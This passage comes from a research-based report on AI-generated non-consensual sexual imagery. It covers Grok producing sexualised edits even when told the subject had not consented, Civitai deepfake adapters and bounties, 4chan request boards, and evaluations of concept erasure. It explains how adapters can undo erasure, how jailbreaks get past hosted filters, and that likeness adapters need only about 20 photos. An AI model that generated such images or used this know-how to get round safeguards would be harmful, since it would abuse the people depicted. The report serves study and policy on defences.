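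In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok did so for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything in between. If the attempts were independent and nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

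Grok answered only seven times that a request was inappropriate. Its other failures included error messages, no response and pictures of a different person, so not every failed prompt is evidence that a safeguard worked. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the rates do not cover such requests.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical prompts, although WIRED had succeeded with ChatGPT and Gemini a month earlier. The companies may have tightened their safeguards in the meantime, but the wording probably mattered too. The abuse was explicit in the Reuters prompts, while a basic request to change someone's clothes doesn't mention consent. Prompts of the first kind are much easier to refuse, and an abuser has no reason to mention a lack of consent. The comparison therefore shows how badly Grok handled an easy case, but not that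 its rivals would refuse a request that leaves out consent.

### X's restrictions and the regulators' response

X's first restriction, on 8 or 9 January, limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. AI Forensics found that verified users, who had made 22% of the images before the change, made virtually all of them afterwards. The number of images fell, but paying users could still make the same edits.

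About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use the public account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of pictures with people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The restriction to paying users may explain part of this fall, since it changed who was asking. Fontana and colleagues found an even lower share, about 3%, for February and March, but they counted something narrower than minimal attire.

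These measurements cover public posts. The new rule did not extend to the separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, often far more explicit than anything the public account had posted. AI Forensics does not explain how it chose the conversations, so the sample can't show how common such use was. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes made with the separate service. In June 2026, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described further tests by WIRED, in which ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the prompts, while Gemini refused one and produced a picture for another.

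Regulators have found the separate service harder to reach as well. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open on 14 October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content but had made no findings on them. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots.

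The European Union has a similar gap. In January 2026, AI Forensics pointed out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, did not cover Grok's own website and app. On 26 January, the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it was examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January but lifted the blocks after X announced its restrictions. In the United States, California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on 16 January to stop generating non-consensual explicit images, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent them.

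Canada's privacy law applied to all three versions of Grok. X and xAI said that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people pictured, and argued that responsibility lay mainly with users. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this argument in June 2026 because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. His decision requires express consent for sexualised deepfakes. He acknowledged that the companies had added several layers of safeguards, but found that they had not shown these worked, so he left the complaint unresolved. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that xAI did not complete a privacy assessment of Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after launch. The commissioner can do little to enforce the decision, and he calls for stronger powers in IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

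### Evasion or a permissive setting

The Reddit thread and the Grok edits may differ only in degree. The thread looks like evasion, since its members traded techniques for getting results that the companies' policies discouraged or forbade, while Grok looks more like a product set to allow the edits. But plain requests also worked on Gemini and ChatGPT, and X and xAI also had policies against non-consensual images. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had deliberately bypassed their safeguards with innocent-sounding words. The Guardian's report partly supports this claim, because it describes X users coaching one another on prompts.

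Users who coach each other aren't always trying to evade safeguards, though. Some of the advice on X was about how the woman should look in the next version, which is useful even when nothing blocks the request. Bouchaud found that direct words for removing clothes and for bikinis were prominent in users' requests, and even a crude word list could have caught many of those requests. The sample also included extremist propaganda made from requests that openly named the groups. AI Forensics concluded that users didn't need to circumvent the system. When X changed its rule for the public account, bikinis largely disappeared but one-piece swimsuits continued, which is consistent with the company having chosen which clothing to allow.

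Users can evade a safeguard only if one is working, so a written policy is not enough to establish evasion. The techniques traded on Reddit suggest evasion, but WIRED's successful plain requests point to a missing or permissive safeguard at Google and OpenAI as well. Grok differed from them in degree on this point. The Reuters results show a wider gap, since Grok usually made the picture even when the user said that the subject had not agreed.

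Grok differed in kind from a separate chatbot because it was built into X. A Reddit user had to find a photograph, upload it to a chatbot and then post the result. On X, a stranger could do all of this with one reply, and the edited picture appeared under the original post, where the person in it and their followers would see it. A better prompt filter would have reduced the number of such pictures, but letting strangers edit people's photographs and publish the results under the original posts was a product design decision.

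## Downloadable models and shared adapters

When X changed its rule about revealing clothing, the change applied at once to everyone who used Grok's public account, because every request passed through computers that X and xAI controlled. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control once people have downloaded the files.

Developers can still set conditions on how people use a model they release. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a licence and a user agreement, as well as a filter that users could easily disable. Kamachee and colleagues judge that the licence and agreement did not substantially hinder misuse either, because a developer can hardly enforce such terms against someone working alone at home.

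People who publish altered models seldom keep the filter. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) catalogued 23,947 models on eight model-sharing hubs, all advertised for uses that at least one large hub prohibits or restricts, such as explicit sexual images. Of these, 22,806 were adapters and 1,141 were complete models. Only 45 of the complete models came with the standard safety filter, and eight of those had instructions for disabling it. Some of the others may have had a different filter, but a person who publishes a model for making sexual images has little reason to include one that blocks them.

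A limit trained into the model is harder to remove, because it is part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine what images it produces. But anyone with the files can change the weights by training the model further. Most users don't have to do this themselves, since they can download an adapter someone else made.

### How an adapter changes a model

A model's weights are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Ordinary training can adjust all of them, which takes a great deal of memory and produces a file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method that Edward Hu and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021. It leaves the original matrices as they are and learns a small correction to some of them:

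W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is an original matrix, and W′ is the one the model uses when the adapter is on. B and A are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only the numbers in B and A.

A matrix with 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns holds 1,638,400 numbers. At rank 16, the adapter's matrices B and A together hold 40,960, or 2.5% as many. That is too few to teach a model to draw from scratch, but the base model can already draw faces, bodies and lighting, so the adapter only has to add what is distinctive about one person, act or style.

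Because the correction is added to the original weights, a user can combine an adapter with different base models or with other adapters. A hub that reviews each file separately can therefore miss harm that comes from combining them. For example, an adapter for a real person's face may come with only ordinary portraits, and a base model for adult images may depict nobody real, but together they can produce NCII.

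To test how much the altered models add, Wang and colleagues ran 34 harmful prompts through 170 of the catalogued models and 18 base models. An AI judge scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The altered models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose, or 3.49 when those prompts included the activation words their creators had specified. This modest gap suggests that the base models could already draw much of this material. However, the score does not measure likeness. A sexual picture of a real person harms that person, even if it is no more explicit than a picture of an invented one.

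### Who the adapters depict

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured the supply of models that imitate real people. The researchers first collected every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four fifths of the models were LoRA adapters. The researchers treated them all as deepfake models because an initial check showed that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. For ethical reasons, they did not run any.

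The "celebrity" label was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had tags referring to Instagram, hundreds more had tags referring to YouTube, Twitch or TikTok, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Forty-six depicted people from film and television, 25 people from music, 14 adult film performers and 13 internet personalities. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the researchers' press release, adds that many of the most popular models depicted people from China, Korea, Japan, the UK and the US.

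The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. These deepfake models were especially common among variants of Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. On Civitai, they made up 35% of the Flux variants in the sample, compared with 11% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Hugging Face had fewer than 200 deepfake models in total.

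Making such an adapter requires few photographs. Some of the most popular ones used about 200, but many creators reported using as few as 20, and one tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Many people have posted 20 photographs of themselves online. Wang and colleagues found 16 adapters whose descriptions stated that the training pictures came from the depicted person's social media accounts.

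It is less clear how many of the 15 million downloads led to sexual images. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy", but only 77 models as "nude" and 46 as "nsfw" (not safe for work). These tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages. Hawkins and colleagues describe a loophole that let creators publish a model capable of such images as long as the sample pictures were not sexual. Download counts also don't measure use, since a person may have deleted an adapter after one try or made thousands of pictures with it.

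A few accounts uploaded a large part of the collection. One had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded only one. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study. Google offers hosted generators that compete with open-weight ones, but it did not fund the research.

### What Civitai's users published

Wei and colleagues studied Civitai's deepfake and sexual models in 2024, along with the images that users posted there. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), that study confirmed that the site held thousands of non-consensual deepfake models and showed that its sexual images drew more engagement than others. Wagner and Cetinic then extended the record to cover 40.6 million images and 231,252 models published by the end of 2024.

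In their data, 33,804 adapters carried the site's flag for a real person, about 15% of all adapters. Hawkins and colleagues found a very similar number of "Celebrity" models, although the two studies used different labels. Both studies describe Civitai before it banned models of real people in 2025. In Wang and colleagues' later catalogue of eight hubs, only 935 models advertised a real person's likeness. Apart from the ban, their search method may explain part of the difference, because it used a fixed list of keywords and could miss the many likeness adapters labelled with little more than a name.

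Wagner and Cetinic also tried to identify the people depicted by extracting names from the file names and asking three language models who each person was. They kept an entry only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were the second largest among women. Language models can identify only people with a public record, so this method misses private individuals, as does a filter based on famous names.

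The share of images on the site that Civitai classified as NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic appear to apply that label to everything above the site's all-ages rating, so the 80% includes suggestive pictures as well as pornography. The figure covers only pictures that users chose to post, and it can't measure NCII because the site forbade sexual images of real people.

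The most popular complete models also tend toward nudity. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded ones a neutral one-word prompt for a woman and another for a man. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The original versions of Stable Diffusion showed a weaker form of the same bias. The test was small, but it suggests that someone who downloads a popular model for harmless purposes may get one that draws nude women by default.

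Training tools may contribute to this drift. Every training picture needs a caption, and many creators use software to write them. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning software for roughly 11,000 popular models. For more than 70% of these, creators had used programs trained on the tags of an anime image board, which include many explicit sexual terms. These programs can give training pictures sexual labels even when the creator did not intend to make a sexual model.

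### Testing concept erasure on users' prompts

Concept erasure is meant to give an open-weight model a safeguard that stays with its files. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test prompts included I2P and the Lexica set, both written by users of image generators, and the sentences from 4chan. Human annotators found nudity, violence or horror in 41% of the pictures that the model without erasure produced from I2P, 54% of those from Lexica and 23% of those from 4chan.

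The researchers told each method to suppress all three themes and measured the reduction with a classifier:

erasure proportion = (N₀ − N) / N₀

N₀ is the number of unsafe pictures from the original model, and N is the number after erasure. A result of 100% would mean no unsafe pictures remained, and a negative result means there were more than before. The table lists five of the 13 methods, from the most effective to one of the least.

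| Method | What it changes | I2P | Lexica | 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | No weights; corrects each step while the model runs | 91.8% | 86.4% | 97.0% |
| AU | Text encoder | 70.5% | 75.4% | 59.5% |
| SalUn | Noise-removing network | 62.2% | 46.6% | 78.0% |
| MACE | Noise-removing network | 33.1% | 37.4% | 10.4% |
| ESD-u | Noise-removing network | 6.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |

SLD-Max did best. It steers every step of image generation away from unwanted content without changing the model's weights, so it is not concept erasure in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues point out that a user can remove the correction by editing the code, which makes it unsuitable for a model that people run themselves. A hosted service could use it, since its users have no access to the code.

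AU had the best overall result of the methods that alter the weights. Its developers trained it against prompts designed to bring the erased content back. If the original model makes 41 unsafe pictures from 100 I2P prompts, a reduction of 70.5% still leaves about 12.

Three of the 13 methods removed less than 10% of the unsafe pictures overall. Chen and colleagues suggest that some need settings tuned to each concept, which would be a disadvantage in a test covering three themes at once. They also note that SPM, one of the weakest, is designed not to act on prompts whose meaning is far from the erased words. That protects harmless pictures, but it probably also makes this kind of erasure ineffective against the mild-sounding prompts that pass a word list.

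Results on users' prompts did not predict results on deliberate attacks. MACE, which removed about a third of the unsafe pictures in the main test, removed 85% when the prompts came from an automated attack. A developer who looked at only one of these tests could choose the wrong method.

Stronger erasure usually damaged harmless pictures too. On ordinary prompts, MACE's images had the worst quality and matched the prompts least well. SalUn learned to associate the whole human body with nudity, so it also suppressed feet and bellies. People who want only lawful, harmless pictures may therefore prefer copies without erasure, which may help keep those copies popular.

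All these tests left the model's weights as they were after erasure. A user who can retrain the model has another option. If erasure has changed a matrix from W to W + E, an adapter can change it again:

W + E + (α/r)BA

The adapter only has to make the model draw the forbidden content again, which it can learn to do from new examples. It does not have to cancel E exactly. With SPM, a user may not even need such an adapter, because the erasure is itself an adapter that the user can leave out.

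The newer defenses against retraining make it slower and more expensive, which may stop many people from trying. But once one person succeeds, they can publish the retrained model or an adapter, and everyone else can download it without doing any training.

### Developers' choices and patterns of misuse

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer's choices before release matter a great deal, even if neither filters nor erasure can restrain a determined user. In their account, a few developers made the later abuse foreseeable by training capable models on sexual material and publishing the weights with weak safeguards.

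OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted service, with filtered training data and checks on prompts and pictures. Four months later, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on loosely filtered web images. In September, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach a model a particular person's appearance from three to five pictures. Communities devoted to NCII formed around Stable Diffusion within months. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make such images of specific people on a large scale, although researchers got some sexual pictures past its safeguards.

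This comparison can't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of releasing the weights, because the two products differed in both. Comparing versions of Stable Diffusion is a better test, since Stability AI published the weights of all of them. Version 2, which was trained on filtered data, had very few adult variants on Civitai, but the next major version, SDXL, released in July 2023, had 19,015. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images after users complained about version 2. But SDXL's technical report gives no details about this, so the inference rests partly on how people used the model. That usage can't also be independent evidence that the training data caused it.

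The evidence on video is more mixed. Kamachee and colleagues selected ten popular open-weight families and compared each one's share of adult search results with its share of other results. A ratio above 1 means that a family is more prominent in adult material than elsewhere. They single out four families:

| Model family | Reddit searches | Models on Civitai and an archive | Videos on Civitai |
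|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Only Wan is above 1 on every measure, and the results for the other three families depend heavily on where the researchers looked. Wan accounted for 94% of the adult videos and 91% of the other videos they counted on Civitai, so people may choose it mainly because it makes good videos, whatever the subject. The figures still support the narrower claim that a few releases underlie most of the adult material.

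This pattern is harder to link to particular safeguards because the developers say so little about them. Alibaba's report on Wan 2.1 has only one sentence about filtering sexual content from the training data. None of the ten developers described any training to suppress sexual content, and none reported a staged release, in which a company opens access gradually and fixes problems before publishing the weights. The researchers wrote to all ten and received one short reply. Developers may have taken measures they didn't disclose, but outsiders can't check which ones worked.

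Kamachee and colleagues also cite a January 2026 finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet. The number of photorealistic AI-made abuse videos the charity discovered rose by 26,362% between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large implies a very low starting number, and the figure does not show how many of the videos came from altered open-weight models.

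The 2026 catalogue further supports the idea that a few releases matter most. Of the altered models with a named base model, 79% belonged to three groups: Illustrious, Pony, and the first two versions of Stable Diffusion. Illustrious and Pony are derived from SDXL. Because other people had retrained SDXL before most of these adapters existed, responsibility is more spread out than a list of original developers suggests. The catalogue also includes many models that imitate copyrighted characters, so its totals do not describe sexual abuse alone.

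### The dispute over open release

Kamachee and colleagues write that open-weight models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let outsiders do safety research, and they do not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. The erasure tests depended on this access, because Chen and colleagues had to alter the model's weights. Artists also use adapters to get styles and details that a general model can't produce from a prompt. Some adults want to make sexual images lawfully and with the consent of everyone shown, which requires nearly the same capabilities as making NCII.

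The drawback of releasing a model is that the developer can't recall it. When Stability AI published a filtered version of Stable Diffusion, people who wanted sexual images kept using the earlier one. Version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues wrote their study, over two years after its release. Developers also can't fix mistakes in the training data of models people have already downloaded. Researchers reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, contained child sexual abuse material. Its maintainers issued a cleaned version in August 2024, but models trained on the original remain in use.

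Critics of open release see this permanence as a reason for more caution before publication. Others may reply that capable models are already available everywhere, so a new developer that adds safeguards only makes its own product less useful. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answer that obstacles reduce harm even when some people get round them. They cite research finding that removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They add that many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill.

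The comparison with piracy is imperfect because someone who gives up looking for a pirated film can buy it, while NCII has no lawful substitute. But the limited skill of many users makes the general point plausible. It also implies that safeguards in new models will matter more as older models fall behind in quality. Users have no reason to struggle with a filtered model if one from 2022 gives equally good results, but those who want the realism or video of a newer model may have to retrain it or wait until somebody else does.

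Developers could test before release how much retraining their safeguards withstand. Kamachee and colleagues note that tests of prompts alone miss the main way people misuse open-weight models, and that none of the ten video developers reported testing a model that had been deliberately retrained on harmful material. From such a test, developers would learn whether removing a safeguard takes an afternoon or several weeks, in time to delay the release. The test can't guarantee safety, because a later attacker may have more data or a better method.

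Some control can also return after release, because many people don't run models at home. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries for the catalogued models at two companies that sell access to image models run on their own computers, which lets customers use an altered model without downloading it. These companies could refuse to offer models advertised for abuse. Because they receive each request, they could also check prompts and finished pictures with filters that customers can't switch off.

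## How requests and know-how pass between users

Someone who has never run an image generator can still get a forbidden picture by asking another user to make it. Online communities divide this work among people with different skills. Requesters want a picture, or a model that can generate pictures of a particular person, but don't know how to make it or don't want to spend the time. Providers make it for them. Jailbreak finders work out how to get past a hosted service's safeguards and often share the method. One person can take on several of these roles, and some requesters later learn to make the pictures themselves.

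### Paid requests on Civitai

In autumn 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which are public requests with a reward in the site's virtual currency (1,000 units cost a dollar). The requester describes what they want, usually with sample pictures, and other users compete to supply it. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early bounties asked for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one asked for a model of a private person with no significant presence online.

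*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers the 4,847 bounties still public at the time of collection, dated 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. Requesters had paid a reward in 84.1% of them, so requests usually produced something the requester accepted.

Most bounties (2,984, or 62%) asked for adapters, and another 1,475 (30%) asked for images. An adapter lets the requester, and anyone else who gets the file, make any number of pictures. Rewards were low, averaging $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for others, and totaled about $27,300. These figures are minimums, because some requesters discussed paying additional people outside the official system. Even so, rewards of this size are unlikely to be the main reason skilled users respond.

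The researchers counted a bounty request as explicit if Civitai had rated any of its sample pictures R or higher, and 43% met this test. In 17% of all bounties, at least one picture had the highest rating, which covers overtly sexual or disturbing material. Some requesters describe explicit content only in words, so the researchers also had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, read the bounties not already counted as explicit. This raised the explicit share to 48%. The explicit share of each week's new bounties grew over time and passed half by September 2024.

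The 43% partly reflects how cautious Civitai's scale is, since an R rating can mean partial nudity or graphic violence. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged pictures in only 1,476 (31%) of the 4,704 bounties with pictures, and many of those flags were for violence. When the researchers treated R-rated pictures as acceptable, the two systems agreed on 84% of the bounties instead of 77%. Most explicit requests were for something other than a real person, so the 43% measures demand for adult material in general rather than for NCII.

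### Bounties for real people

Ghosh and colleagues confirmed that 323 bounties, 6.7% of the total, asked for the likeness of a real person. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 men. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models.

GPT-4.1 picked out the candidates, and a person checked each one. In a trial on 150 bounties, the model's choice of theme agreed well with the human annotator's, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used a single annotator to limit how many people saw disturbing material. That person could remove false alarms from the model's list but did not search the rest for requests the model had missed.

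The study classed only 24 of the 323 requests as explicit, and this number is probably too low. GPT-4.1 refused to process the most explicit pictures, so for bounties that Civitai had rated explicit, the researchers gave it only the title and description, and it could easily have missed a request that identified its target only in a photograph. The other 299 counted as non-explicit because Civitai had rated none of their sample pictures R or higher. The text of some may still have asked for sexual pictures, because GPT-4.1 separated out requests for real people before it checked for explicit wording. Even an adapter trained on ordinary portraits can make such pictures when combined with an adult model, and the study could not track how people used the files.

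In four cases, the requester claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse. One mentioned a spouse only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody on the site could verify such a claim, and the person in the pictures had no way to confirm or deny it.

The researchers measured how concentrated the requests were with the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

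Here xᵢ is the number of bounties that requester i posted, and n is the number of requesters. G is 0 if everyone posted the same number and approaches 1 if one person posted nearly all of them. G was 0.45 for bounties depicting real people, 0.41 for non-explicit bounties and 0.37 for explicit ones. The most active fifth of requesters posted about 56%, 53% and 49% of the bounties in these categories, respectively.

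The differences between categories are modest. At most about 180 requesters posted the 323 bounties for real people, because the less active four fifths posted about 44% of them, or 142, and each requester posted at least one. The most active fifth, at most 36 accounts, averaged at least five bounties each. A site with millions of users could have staff review that many accounts by hand.

Civitai marked some of these requests with a notice that the site allowed only work-safe pictures and non-commercial use. The notice also gave the person depicted a way to ask for removal. It appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit bounties for real people but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58.3%). The second group is small, but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance. Civitai does not publish how it assigns the notice. If it relies partly on requesters to declare that their target is real, those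 who want explicit pictures have a reason not to declare it. Requests with the notice stayed online, and some bounties for real people kept appearing after Civitai banned them in August 2024.

### Free requests on an anonymous board

On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, users asked openly for sexual fakes, paid nothing and could name anyone as a target. A requester typically posted an ordinary photograph with a few words about what they wanted. If a provider active in the thread took the request, they posted the picture or video as a reply. The requester did not need a model, an account with a generator or any knowledge of prompts.

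The researchers downloaded 49,874 pictures and videos posted between 27 January and 8 March 2026. One classifier discarded pictures that were not sexual, and a commercial detector, Hive AI, then identified 13,539 of the remaining pictures as AI-made. Hive AI tends to miss photographs in which software has replaced only the clothing, because most of the picture is real. The researchers therefore trained their own detector on 206 examples, and it found another 2,363. This detector had a perfect score in testing, but the test used only 42 pictures. The researchers also checked a random sample of 200 videos by hand, found that over 98% were AI-made sexual content, and so counted all 8,203 videos that they could process. Errors at each step carry over into the total of 24,105.

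The researchers used a language model to identify requests by going through each post. It classified an ordinary photograph with little or no text as a probable request, since many users made requests that way. The researchers checked 200 posts and found that the model had classified 95% of them correctly. It identified 16,876 requests, about one post in five. Another AI system classified whether each target was a celebrity, counting influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities.

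| | Celebrities | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,261 | 12,615 | 16,876 |
| Requests with a matched response | 1,074 | 2,740 | 3,814 |
| Matched response rate | 25.2% | 21.7% | 22.6% |
| Share of all sexual fakes found | 44.2% | 55.8% | 100% |

Three quarters of the requests (74.75%) were for people the classifier did not recognise as celebrities. These people made up a smaller share of the finished fakes, probably because users also posted fakes that nobody in the thread had requested, many of them of celebrities. Of the 2,700 celebrities identified, the 50 most targeted accounted for 38% of the celebrity material. Fakes of other people were spread over far more targets, with only a few of each person, and rarely appeared outside the thread where they were first posted.

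The studies of shared adapters found mainly famous women, partly because creators have more reason to publish an adapter when many people want pictures of the same person. A request for pictures of a classmate or former partner may interest only one user, and a provider can meet it with a tool that needs a single photograph. A count of public adapters will therefore miss most of the demand for images of private individuals.

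Cui and colleagues infer that users mostly target people in their own social circles, which goes somewhat beyond the data. A person the classifier does not recognise could be an acquaintance or a stranger whose photograph the requester found online. The classifier was also wrong about 12 of the 100 pictures in a test. Some threads do support the inference, because providers asked requesters how they knew the target. It is safer to conclude that most requests were for people without a large public following.

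The response rate is also approximate. The researchers counted a request as answered if any fake in the same thread showed the face in the requester's photograph or, when there was no photograph, the person named. They think the true rate is higher because the software could not match unclear faces. The count would also miss anything delivered privately. But it could include pictures posted for another reason, most likely of celebrities. If the figures are right, about 93 requests a day received a visible result for free, while more than three quarters of requests apparently received none.

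### The providers

About 91% of posts on the board had no username, so the researchers could study individual providers only among users who gave one. They defined an active provider as a named user who posted at least five fakes during the 41 days, and found 61. Together these users posted 4,981 fakes, or 20.66% of the total. The most prolific posted 780, and the top ten posted nearly two thirds of the group's fakes.

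The paper concludes that a small group of producers sustains the board. The figures fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because nobody knows who posted most of the other 79%. The same 61 people may have posted some of it anonymously, or it may have come from thousands of occasional users. Removing a few dozen people would cut supply sharply in the first case but much less in the second.

The evidence that active providers attract requests is better. Such providers opened the five threads with the most requests, and requests overall peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads. Some of these requesters may have been waiting for a provider or moved from another thread, so it is uncertain how many asked only because a provider opened a thread.

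Providers also influenced who became a target. Six of the ten most productive providers opened threads that set their own conditions. Some refused requests for celebrities, and others accepted only targets of a particular ethnicity or preferred young women. A few favoured requesters who gave the target's name and their relationship to her. Naming the target makes the abuse worse because it can publicly attach a private person's name to the fake.

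The providers seem to have had at least two motives. Frequent responders gained a reputation on the board, and some put contact details for a private chat service in their posts or usernames, apparently using the free pictures to attract paying customers.

### How newcomers learn

Of the 61 active providers, 17 also gave practical advice in the threads on topics such as hardware, prompts and training adapters. A requester who follows this advice can become a provider, so the supply of pictures doesn't depend entirely on current providers.

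Detailed instructions were rare on the board, where people came mainly to exchange pictures. Cui and colleagues found links to only two complete guides elsewhere, one for images and one for video. Neither required a background in machine learning. The video guide was a general tutorial for Alibaba's Wan model and was not written for making sexual fakes, so a site that removes guides to abuse would have little reason to remove it.

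The threads and guides also contained working links to 4,216 models. Publishers had described 1,451 of these as suitable for explicit content, and 864 of those were adapters for a particular person, nearly always a female celebrity. Most of the explicit models were on a site that keeps copies of files after other hubs delete them.

Medeiros and colleagues found a similar exchange between experts and newcomers when they compared 4chan with Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, users shared 156 adapters depicting 141 female celebrities, while on Reddit they posted links to 54 commercial nudification apps. This difference fits the researchers' view that 4chan attracts people with more technical skill. An adapter is useful only to someone who can run a model, but an app requires little more than a photograph and sometimes a payment. Many of the Reddit links, though, were advertisements.

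Know-how can also spread separately from requests. After 4chan closed the request board in May 2026, dozens of guides circulated on its technology board, as Open Measures reported in *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*. The company, which builds tools for tracking harmful content online, found more than 36,000 posts there between 20 May and 8 September that used at least one of 41 terms about AI image-making, though many had nothing to do with abuse. The guides seldom mentioned sexual images of real people, but the threads regularly attracted replies from users who said they wanted to make such images. Moderators who judge each post separately would find little to object to in most of the guides.

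### The tools behind the pictures

Cui and colleagues also used Hive AI to estimate which models made the images and videos. By its estimates, the Stable Diffusion family made 42.4% of the images, followed by Flux with 15.3%. Wan made 66.5% of the videos, followed by Hunyuan, another open-weight family, with 7.3%.

The image percentages leave out the 2,363 photographs in which software had replaced only the clothing, because the detector can't reliably identify the model behind such edits. Stable Diffusion's share of all the fake images would fall to about 36% if it made none of these and rise to 51% if it made all of them. Sources other than the four families named above also account for 42% of the images and 26% of the videos. Open-weight models clearly supplied much of the material, but these percentages alone can't show how much came from hosted services.

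The choice of model varied with whether the target was a celebrity. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people, probably because so many celebrity adapters are made for SDXL. Wan accounted for 61.0% of the videos of celebrities and 70.7% of those of other people, a smaller difference in the opposite direction. A video model that can animate a single photograph works equally well for targets who have no adapter.

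Jailbreaks of general-purpose services appeared in only a small number of cases, although users did share links to such services, including Grok and Meta AI. A provider with an unfiltered model doesn't need a jailbreak, and neither does a requester who has found a provider. The researchers do not give an exact count, and the true number could be higher because a finished picture may not show that its maker used a jailbreak. Jailbreaks were important to the groups that misused Microsoft's services, because their members depended on generators they could not download. The evidence suggests that better filters on hosted services would have prevented only a small part of what users posted on this board.

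### People who make the pictures and people who find jailbreaks

Forum posts show what people share but seldom how they learned to make it or why they made it. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (2026), Mink, Qin and Redmiles interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, most of them recruited from an online community that bans non-consensual material. The interviews took place between April and August 2025 and lasted 73 minutes on average. The participants lived in 13 countries and included hobbyists, artists, two sex workers, people building commercial tools and moderators of large communities.

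Twenty-two of the 28 participants made visual content. Sixteen built their own systems from parts such as open-weight models and adapters, which they ran at home or on rented computers. Seven used ready-made applications, either general services they misused or apps designed for sexual content. Four took commissions. Some participants belong to more than one group.

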